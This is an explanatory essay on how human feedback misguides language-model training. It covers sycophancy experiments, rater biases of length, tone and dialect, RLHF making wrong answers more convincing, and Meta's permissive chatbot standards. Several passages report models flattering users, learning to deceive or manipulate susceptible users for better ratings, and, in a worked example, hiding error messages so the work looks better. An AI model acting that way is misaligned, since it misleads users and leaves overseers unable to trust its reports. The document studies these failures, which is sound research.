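The headline result was that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported this as "49 percent more likely than a human," which is a relative difference, but the paper's own figures imply percentage points. On the advice questions, the chart gives each model's difference from a human rate of 39%, and the average difference is 48. The counts in the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), agree, with the models endorsing the user's action 87% of the time on average, more than twice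 as often as the humans did.

The 49 is probably the average of three results: 48 points on the advice questions, 51% on the Reddit posts and 47% on the harmful acts. If so, it is an odd comparison with humans. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero only because the researchers selected posts that the community had condemned, and the paper gives no human rate for the harmful acts.

The advice figures also leave out replies without a clear stance, which made up between 57% and 86% of the models' replies. Across all replies in the preprint's data, the models were still twice as likely as the humans to explicitly endorse the user, but the gap is only 13 points (25% against 12%). The gap in criticism is wider, with humans explicitly disapproving in 19% of replies and the models in only 3%. Columnists and popular Reddit commenters may be blunter than most people, so the choice of humans could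 explain some of that difference.

Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the April update. It endorsed the user in 91% of the advice replies that took a stance. GPT-5, which has a reputation for coldness, also scored 91%, so a model can lose the gushing tone that users complained about and still take their side.

### What the flattery did to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either took the narrator's side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, participants talked with GPT-4o for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behavior as either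 justified or unjustified.

Participants used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise make amends. The table shows how much the sycophantic group's average ratings differed from the critical group's.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
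| Imagined dispute, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the stated source of the reply significantly changed these effects. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

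Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, and in the live chats they said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They did not seem to notice that it took their side. In the preprint's analysis of written comments, 7% of participants described the sycophantic model as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the critical one.

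The experiments had no neutral condition, which complicates the claim that users prefer sycophancy. In the live chats, the researchers told the critical model to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." Some participants may have rated it lower for condemning them rather than for disagreeing. Nobody established who was at fault in the live conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel less apologetic. The imagined disputes are better evidence on this point because participants gave higher ratings to replies that contradicted the Reddit verdict, though that verdict is only a majority opinion.

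A developer can therefore see approval rise while the advice gets worse. A thumbs-up records how the user felt just after reading the answer. A user who follows advice to skip an apology and loses a friend over it months later is unlikely to go back and change the rating.

### What averages and public votes miss

Williams and colleagues (2024) studied this problem before the ChatGPT update by training language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. Some of the models learned to manipulate or deceive users to get better feedback. When only a minority of users were susceptible, the models could learn to target them and behave normally with everyone else. Simulated users are a crude substitute for real ones, but the experiments show that a check based only on average approval can miss this kind of targeting.

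This weakness could be serious for A/B tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI later found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven of them. If all seven loved a model that encouraged their delusions, their clicks would slightly improve its score.

Public voting on LM Arena, the new name of Chatbot Arena, has a similar problem. Schechner and colleagues report that early versions of GPT-4o, heavily trained on user signals, showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. When OpenAI placed one on the site anonymously, it did far better than expected. Voters may have valued something useful that those tests don't measure, such as clear writing. But they may also have rewarded flattery, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that voters there favored answers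 that validated the user. Since 2024, the site's operators have offered rankings adjusted for length and formatting, because both help win votes, but those adjustments don't remove any advantage from agreeing with the user.

In the December memo, Altman gave topping LM Arena as an example of what better use of user signals should achieve. LM Arena ranks models by the public's side-by-side choices. A developer that trains on users' choices of this kind and then measures success by the public's repeats the weakness of the April A/B tests with a larger group of people.

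### What users caught

User feedback is still useful. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users also often know things that a paid rater cannot, such as whether the code ran on their computer or whether the answer addressed the question they meant to ask. Their feedback is most reliable when they can check the result and least reliable when they are asking to be told they were right.

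Users also exposed the April fault within days, after OpenAI's automated tests had missed it and its managers had overruled the testers who sensed it. They did so mainly by posting ChatGPT's answers publicly and saying what was wrong with them. The trial users' clicks had favored the update, but a developer cannot tell from a click whether an answer solved the problem or just felt good to read.

Users also complain only about flattery they notice. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the objections to HH came from OpenAI's most vocal users and concerned blatant flattery. GG had been in ChatGPT for about a month by then, and users' reactions to its flattery had not led OpenAI to withdraw it. OpenAI made GG the default again after rolling back HH.

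## Errors raters cannot see

Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery because they could see it in the replies. A false claim in the summary of a long report is harder to notice. The rater may lack the time to check it or the expertise to recognize that it is false, or may be unable to see what the model did. The rater still has to choose between answers, and can judge their length, tone and neatness at a glance.

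In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined how much factual accuracy affects overall ratings. One group of crowd workers marked ten kinds of error in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusals to fulfil the request lowered scores most, while factual errors and departures from the source lowered them much less.

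Carelessness is a poor explanation. The researchers planted some answers that belonged to a different prompt, and workers rated the planted answer below the other answer more than 97% of the time. But they also marked the planted answers as less factual, even though an off-topic answer can be true. Their overall impression seems to have influenced their judgment of the facts.

### Length

A longer answer may contain more useful information, so preferring it isn't always a mistake, but it is when the extra length is padding. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a model trained against a reward model built from Stack Exchange users' upvotes learned to write long answers of lower quality.

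Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, separated length from correctness using grade-school math problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (both under 200 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). They counted how often five public reward models scored each correct answer above the incorrect one. The one older model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but it scored the padded correct answer above the incorrect one much more often.

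Several newer reward models had the opposite fault. They were more likely to score an incorrect answer above a correct one when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. On a broader set of prompts, however, one newer model that led a public ranking at the time still tended to give longer answers somewhat higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.27, against 0.61 for the older model). Some of this tendency may be justified, since longer answers to open questions are often better.

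### Confident tone

To test the effect of tone, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer either authoritatively or cautiously. They checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves and compared their findings with crowd workers' ratings. The workers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without special instructions, whereas the researchers found fewer. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their checks are an imperfect standard.

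Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. The correlation alone doesn't show that an assertive tone raised the scores, because good answers may also sound more assertive.

Raters seem to respond mainly to expressions of doubt, rather than to expressions of confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) searched the preference datasets behind an open reward model for phrases that express certainty or uncertainty. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%), so there was no sign that raters rewarded them. The reward model showed the same pattern much more strongly. When given only the opening words of an answer, it scored plain statements at 4.03 on average, confident ones at 0.82 and hedged ones at −1.86.

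These counts do not prove that raters were wrong to reject the hedged answers, because those answers may also have been worse in other ways. Fein and colleagues avoided this problem by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to an otherwise identical answer. Hedging the correct answer this way reduced the reward models' accuracy at picking it by an average of 22.6%. All five models also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged, although a developer should want the opposite.

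The direction of this bias depends partly on what developers ask for, as InstructGPT's hedging about the pumpkin suggests. Without an instruction to reward humility, a penalty on hedging can train a model to state its guesses plainly, and readers treat plain statements as confident ones. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on explicitly confident ones.

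### Polish

Answers written in complex language also tend to get higher ratings. In Hosking and colleagues' data, the correlation between complexity and overall quality was 0.53. Trusting complex answers was partly justified, since the researchers found fewer factual errors in them, but workers wrongly perceived them as less repetitive.

Reward models can also use formatting as a shortcut for judging quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type as biases, alongside length. A model can add any of these without improving the content of its answer.

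Reward models can also respond to a familiar writing style. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of ten language models' writing, and found weak correlations with the scores of all five reward models. The average strength was about 0.1, but some language models' styles had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4. Raters need not have liked those styles for their own sake. If one company's models wrote many of the better answers in the training data, a reward model could learn to recognize that company's style instead of the answers' quality.

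### Which biases engineers can remove

Fein and colleagues tried a simple correction. They compared a reward model's internal activity on two versions of the same answers, such as hedged and plain ones, found the direction in which the activity differed, and subtracted that direction before the model computed its score. This reduced the biases about length and hedging, and in three of the five models it also reduced a bias about the order of answer choices. At most, the corrections lowered average accuracy on a general test of reward models from 70.1% to 69.3%.

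The repair did not work for sycophancy. The reward models favored a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Subtracting the direction associated with agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

Removing one bias may strengthen another, because features such as length, formatting and tone tend to occur together. Fein and colleagues warn of this, and it is the central claim of *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). An engineer who corrects for length and then checks only length would miss the change. Most of Fein and colleagues' tests used questions with known answers. Surface features could matter more where nobody can check the answer, but their effect is harder to measure there.

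### How often people accept wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judge answers under time limits. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

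The participants judged answers from models before and after RLHF. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer, counting only questions that both versions got wrong. The reward model in the first row learned from people's judgments of similar answers, and the one in the second row learned from votes on Chatbot Arena.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF | Change in overall approval |
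|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, specialized reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. Participants accepted many wrong answers even before RLHF, and afterwards they misjudged 58.5% of the answers in the first setting, which is worse than chance. Their effort did not drop. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs.

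These results are much better evidence about the participants than about ordinary RLHF. In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passages. The model being trained saw passages cut so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. When they reran the general reward model setting with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with people. The false-positive rates still measure how often these participants accepted these wrong answers, but standard training might not produce a similar increase.

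### When the rater sees only part of the work

A reward model can't assess whether an answer is faithful to a passage that isn't in its input. People who rate an AI agent's work often lack similar information. ChatGPT users, for example, rate answers without seeing the web pages the model used. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what RLHF does in such cases.

Let s be everything that happened during a task, and let G(s) be its true value to the rater. The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file. Several different courses of events may produce the same log, so the rater assigns each possible course s′ a probability B(s′ | O(s)). The rater then judges the work by its expected value under those beliefs:

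G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

with the sum taken over every possible s′. The rater compares two pieces of work as in the Bradley–Terry formula, but with these estimates in place of the true values. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so the reward model learns G_obs, and training makes the work look as good as possible to the rater.

The rater can be wrong in two directions. The overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Lang and colleagues use these errors, averaged over everything the model does, to define two failures relative to the truly best behavior:

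- **Deceptive inflation:** the model's work looks better to the rater than the best behavior would, and the rater overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification:** the model's work is truly worse than the best behavior, but the rater underestimates it less.

Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrated both with housework in an interview, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024). One child sweeps dirt under the couch, which makes the house look cleaner than it is. Another keeps carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents can see that work is under way, which takes longer and interrupts their television. Deceptive inflation can arise without any intent to deceive, as long as training reinforces behavior that happens to give the rater a false impression.

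Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF settles on behavior that is not truly the best, raters must overestimate that behavior more on average than they would the best behavior, underestimate it less, or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always produce the same observation. RLHF's choice looks at least as good as the best behavior but is actually worse, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger than it is for the best behavior. That difference equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error, so the first must be higher or the second lower.

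### A worked example

Suppose an assistant is asked to repair a damaged file, and the rater sees only the log. A successful repair is worth 10 points and always appears in the log. A failed repair is worth −5 if the log contains the error message and −8 if the assistant suppresses it, because then nobody knows that the file needs attention. Skipping the repair is worth 0. Skipping and a hidden failure both leave the log empty.

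A trusting rater thinks an empty log has a 25% chance of concealing a failure, and so values it at 0.25 × (−8), or −2. A suspicious rater puts the chance at 75% and values the log at −6. The table gives the average value of each behavior for an easier repair, which succeeds 60% of the time, and a harder one, which succeeds 30% of the time.

| Repair | Behavior | True value | Trusting rater's estimate | Suspicious rater's estimate |
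|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Skip it | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| Easier | Try, showing errors | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Easier | Try, hiding errors | 2.8 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Harder | Skip it | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| Harder | Try, showing errors | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Harder | Try, hiding errors | −2.6 | 1.6 | −1.2 |

On the easier repair, the best behavior is to attempt the repair and show any errors. The trusting rater's feedback instead teaches the assistant to hide errors, because that looks worth 5.2 points. This is deceptive inflation, and the rater overestimates by 2.4 points on average. The suspicious rater's feedback produces the best behavior.

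On the harder repair, the assistant should do nothing. The suspicious rater's feedback now leads it to try anyway and show the errors, since an empty log would look worse. The assistant gives up half a point of true value to avoid suspicion, which is called overjustification. Filan suggested that a developer who worries about undetected faults might welcome some of this behavior because it keeps people informed. Whether losing half a point is worthwhile depends on how much the developer values the information, and these payoffs don't include that value.

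Whatever raters believe about empty logs, RLHF would not train the assistant to skip the harder repair. If the assistant attempts the repair and hides any errors, the log will either show a success or be empty, so on average this always looks better than skipping.

### When more information is enough

In Lang and colleagues' model, better-informed raters can solve the problem completely. If raters see everything and choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, unlimited comparisons reveal the true difference in value between any two sequences of events, which is all RLHF needs to identify the best behavior. This condition is hard to meet because raters must also take in what they see. Wen and colleagues' readers had the passage in front of them, but three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully.

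Raters do not always need to see everything, as long as they can distinguish outcomes that look the same but differ in value. In the repair example, one extra log line recording whether the assistant attempted the repair would be enough, because the rater could then tell a hidden failure from a skipped repair. AI critics that point out errors to raters could help in the same way, if they find the errors that matter.

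A rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaves could also get the right answer. Knowing that it always tried the repair and hid its errors, the rater would read an empty log as a failure and correctly value this behavior at 2.8 points. Lang and colleagues prove that a perfectly rational rater with full knowledge of the assistant's behavior and its environment would judge it correctly on average, even without observing anything, but they call these assumptions unrealistic. Raters usually have to judge a model without knowing how it behaves, and its behavior changes during training.

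When fitting the reward model, developers might instead correct for what raters believe, but even perfect knowledge of those beliefs may not be enough. The trusting rater's feedback shows only that an empty log is worth −2 on average. That average fits a hidden failure worth −8 and a skipped repair worth 0, but also a hidden failure worth 10 and a skipped repair worth −6. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, accounting for the rater's beliefs led to the best behavior in three of four cases where standard RLHF had failed. They attribute one of those successes to luck because the feedback was not enough to determine which behavior was best.

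Sometimes raters can't fix the problem by choosing differently. Lang and colleagues give an example with three actions, in which the best action usually leads to an outcome that looks identical to a worse one, and occasionally to a third outcome that looks different. Whichever observation the rater favors, one of the other two actions produces it more reliably, so RLHF never selects the best one. The rater would need to see something that distinguishes the two identical-looking outcomes. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few complete inspections with many partial ones that take less effort, or letting raters question the model about what they can't see. Questioning the model works only if its answers are true, and a rater who can't see the work may be unable to check them.

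## Who the raters are and how they work

Raters who have all the relevant information still disagree, because their judgments also depend on who they are and their working conditions. Developers often hire raters through a few vendors or platforms, and these raters may share habits of judgment that the model's users don't.

### Dialect and beliefs in toxicity labels

Some of the clearest evidence comes from toxicity detectors, which learn from people's labels to flag offensive posts. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap and colleagues, 2019) examined several widely used datasets and found that toxicity labels correlated with features of African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. Detectors trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in the dialect as other tweets. Raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive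 when told its dialect, so some of the original labels were probably misreadings.

In a second study, *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people in the United States rate the same 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). The same scale correlated at only 0.09 with rating posts in African American English as racist. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these dialect posts, so recruiting more Black raters might do less to correct dialect labels than one would expect. In a larger set of 571 posts, with six raters per post, conservative raters found the dialect posts more offensive and more racist.

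The researchers also compared these ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of other raters (0.17). The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers call the comparison a pilot.

Reward models also handle African American English less well. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used automatic rules to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into the dialect. All 17 reward models they tested picked the better answer less often after translation, by 4 percentage points on average. One model had correctly favored refusing to reveal a partner's iPhone PIN, but after translation it favored the answer that gave the PIN as "1234."

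The reward models also scored mainstream answers above translated ones, even when the prompt was in African American English. This is weaker evidence of bias, because the translations may have sounded unnatural. On pairs of texts written by people, the results were mixed, and slightly more models favored the dialect than mainstream English. Replying in mainstream English may not be a fault either, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable. The loss of accuracy is harder to excuse, but Mire and colleagues suggest that it comes partly from the scarcity of the dialect in preference datasets. If so, the raters may not have been prejudiced and may just have had few such answers to compare.

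### Prejudice that human feedback left in place

Raters can also fail to remove a prejudice that a model learned elsewhere. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 language models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, some matched for meaning. Without mentioning race, they measured which adjectives each model associated with the writer. They called these associations covert stereotypes and compared them with overt ones, which they obtained by asking about African Americans directly.

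GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, had much more favorable overt stereotypes than its predecessor GPT-3, which had no such training. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05 for overt stereotypes and from −1.15 to −1.03 for covert ones, the latter change being too small to distinguish from chance. This compares only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways too. In mock trials where the defendant's own words were the only evidence, the models tested convicted 68.7% of the time when those words were in African American English and 62.1% when they were in standard English.

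Hofmann and colleagues trace the prejudice to pretraining text, which includes parodies of the dialect. They add that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. The overseers' mistake was to leave such examples out, and it was easier to overlook because what the model said about race had improved. Engineers' choices about pretraining text may also contribute. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites findings that data filters disproportionately remove African American English, which makes up at most 0.18% of documents in major datasets.

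Newer models show similar prejudice. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, all from 2024, score 2,019 matched pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. All three generally scored the African American English versions less favorably. The gap usually widened when a model scored both versions together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Naming the dialects in these side-by-side comparisons often widened it further. This seems to contradict the 2024 finding that models are more favorable when race is explicit, but the labels named a dialect rather than a race. Fine-tuning Llama to give both versions the same score reduced the gap on only half of the traits when the model scored the tweets separately.

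Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models with downloadable weights on descriptions of prospective tenants, neighbors and roommates. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin both drew more negative adjectives than standard American English. The effects were small, only modestly larger than those of a meaningless change such as saying that a person likes red rather than blue. Both 2026 studies show that the prejudice survives in trained models, but neither retests how human feedback affects it, because neither compared models before and after feedback.

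### Whose opinions a model gives

Feedback may also change which people's opinions a model reflects. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with how 60 demographic groups had answered, and scored the similarity, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

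The answers of OpenAI's pretrained model davinci were closer to those of people earning under $30,000 (0.801) than to those of people earning $100,000 or more (0.777).Text-davinci-003, a later model trained with human feedback, was closer to the higher earners (0.708) than to the lower earners (0.692). It was also closer to liberals than to conservatives. It matched all of these groups less closely than davinci did, partly because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, while real groups are divided.

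The groups that OpenAI's feedback-trained models matched best resemble InstructGPT's raters, who were mostly young, white or Southeast Asian, and college-educated. Almost none were 65 or older, an age group that all nine models represented poorly. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the raters passed on their opinions, because OpenAI has not published the data or the rater pool behind its production models. AI21's feedback-trained model showed no comparable shift, so human feedback does not always have this effect. Most poll questions have no correct answer, so a shift in opinions is an error only if the developer wanted the model to reflect the public or to take no side.

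### When raters differ for unrecorded reasons

A reward model has to merge the judgments of raters who disagree into a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's income, mood or instructions. The paper proves that a reward model trained in the usual way ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often each answer beats each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

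Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them as B, C, A. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each answer to each of the others.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

A wins both of its pairings, but B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these figures puts B about 0.53 points above A. The reward model therefore predicts that 63% of raters would choose B over A, when only 45% would. If the engineers had left out C, which nobody ranks first, A would have scored highest.

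None of these raters made a mistake, and B may well be the better answer. Whether it is depends on how strongly people feel, which comparisons don't record. Suppose the majority values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, while the minority values them at 0, 10 and 5. B is worth 9.45 on average and A 5.5. But if the majority's values are 10, 1 and 0 and the minority's are 8, 10 and 9, A is worth 9.1 and B about 5. Both sets of values produce the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, with hidden context, no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. The developer is wrong to treat the score as a measure of what most raters want, or of how much good an answer does.

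Raters who understand the rule could also exploit it. If the majority falsely reported that they preferred C to B, B's count would fall to 0.90 and C's would rise to 1.00, so A would win with 1.10.

Merging different people's feedback can do harm when a minority has more at stake. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need it.

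The hidden context can also be the instruction the developer gives raters. Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset combines comparisons that raters made for helpfulness with comparisons they made for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7%, and the combined model on 25.1%. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at recognizing helpful answers, so discarding the helpfulness comparisons would not have worked.

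They then trained a reward model to give each answer a range of scores. Ranking answers by the low end of that range reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%, but it also lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. This method doesn't require a record of which instruction a rater followed.

### Pay, pressure and distressing work

Working conditions can be hidden context too. If a vendor pays by the comparison, a rater who stops to check a claim earns less per hour than one who goes by tone. Time limits may have a similar effect, but Wen and colleagues gave every reader the same three minutes, so their experiment did not isolate that effect. Instructions can influence all the raters at once. When OpenAI's researchers asked for humility, they probably got needless hedging. Researchers improved raters' judgments in another case by telling them which dialect a tweet was in.

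Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained strain also changes what raters reward. They cite reports of low pay, insecure contracts, high volumes and repeated exposure to violent or abusive material. Those reports mostly concern content moderators and people who label unsafe text, and there is much less public evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. Strain could carry over if the same workers do both jobs. Comparing answers can also be distressing, for instance when the conversation is about suicide. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters will favor answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation, but they have no results yet.

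Their mathematical claim is that a shared shift survives averaging. Let p₀ be the chance that a rater prefers a validating answer under normal conditions, f the fraction of comparisons that raters make under strain, and δ the amount by which strain raises that chance. The recorded preference is then

p = p₀ + f·δ

If strain affects 20% of comparisons and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the same side in each, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove this bias, even if the raters never influenced one another.

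Similarity among coworkers leaves the average shift at 3 points but makes it harder to measure. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the data are only as informative as data from about 48 independent raters.

In the Bradley–Terry formula, 53% corresponds to a lead of 0.12 points. If there were only two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and the penalty coefficient were 0.2 as in the pumpkin example, training would raise the favored answer's share to about 65%. A small effect on raters could therefore matter, but nobody knows the true values of f and δ.

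The first study that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan would put 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tülu 3 to see whether the study's measures of emotional style are reliable. Even a clear difference between versions would not show that strained raters caused it, because GPT-4o judged the new comparisons used to train that model. Developers may also make a chatbot warmer on purpose. Testing whether raters' strain had an effect would require records of what each rater had recently seen and how long they had been working, or an experiment that varied those conditions.

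### Whether disagreement is an error

Quality checks based on agreement treat a rater who differs from the rest as a likely source of error. Many researchers object to this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Plank, who argues that variation in labels is often informative, and Davani and colleagues, who found that models that preserve each rater's perspective can outperform majority voting on subjective tasks. Sap and colleagues also recommend modeling the spread of labels and reporting the raters' attitudes and demographics, but they leave open whose perspective a detector should follow.

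Each side is right about some disagreements. If a rater stops calling a tweet offensive after learning what dialect it is written in, the first label was probably a mistake by the rater's own standards. The same goes for a choice the rater would reverse after a night's sleep. But a rater who sees nothing racist in a post asking why there is no white history month may give the same answer however much time or information they have. A developer needs a definition of racism to call that answer wrong. A developer who averages the labels still adopts a definition, whichever one the raters' beliefs happen to imply.

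A more representative pool doesn't always help either. If low-income students made up 40% of the admissions chatbot's raters instead of 20%, the majority would still prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, and the chatbot would learn to leave it out. It could serve both groups if the reward model took into account which students needed aid and the chatbot asked students whether they did.

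## Written rules that ask for the wrong behavior

Raters can follow their instructions exactly and still train a model to behave badly, as InstructGPT's raters probably did when they rewarded needless hedging. A written rule may permit something harmful or apply to cases its writers didn't foresee. It may also conflict with another rule, or leave a gap that raters and models fill by guessing.

### A rule that permitted harm

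Meta's *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, a document of more than 200 pages, defined which chatbot replies staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's AI products. The standards allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual," according to an August 2025 Reuters report reprinted by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. One approved example was a reply admiring the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The standards did prohibit describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

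The standards described acceptable replies, not necessarily ideal ones. Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz explained in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025) that Meta would not adjust the model to prevent a reply that counted as acceptable. A permissive rule can therefore do harm by removing a correction. Suppose a chatbot flirts with a user who has said they are 13. A rater who follows the standards passes the reply, and if training also rewards replies that users enjoy, nothing counteracts that reward.

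It is unclear how much this rule changed the chatbots' behavior. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found them engaging in sexual roleplay with users of all ages, and the standards appear to have prohibited some of this roleplay. Meta admitted that its enforcement was inconsistent, so the rule was probably only part of the problem.

Meta called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies," but it is disputed whether they were a drafting mistake or a choice. Court documents described in DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) show that Meta's head of child safety policy objected in January 2024 to letting adults create underage romantic companions. According to a meeting summary from February, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted the company to be "less restrictive than proposed." According to another message, however,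 he wanted to block sexually explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers. Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing, and Meta accused New Mexico's attorney general of cherry-picking. The messages concern the companion chatbots in general and don't explain how the passages about children got into the standards.

Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them but left others unrevised at the time. The standards had also let its chatbot argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Contractors later received new guidelines, which Business Insider obtained. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reports that the new guidelines prohibit romantic roleplay if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one.

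In January 2026, shortly before a trial in New Mexico, Meta stopped teenagers from using its AI characters. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta planned to replace them with a version that had parental controls and was limited to topics such as sports and education. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October the company let parents see which topics their children raise in that app, but not the conversations themselves.

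### Good aims applied too widely

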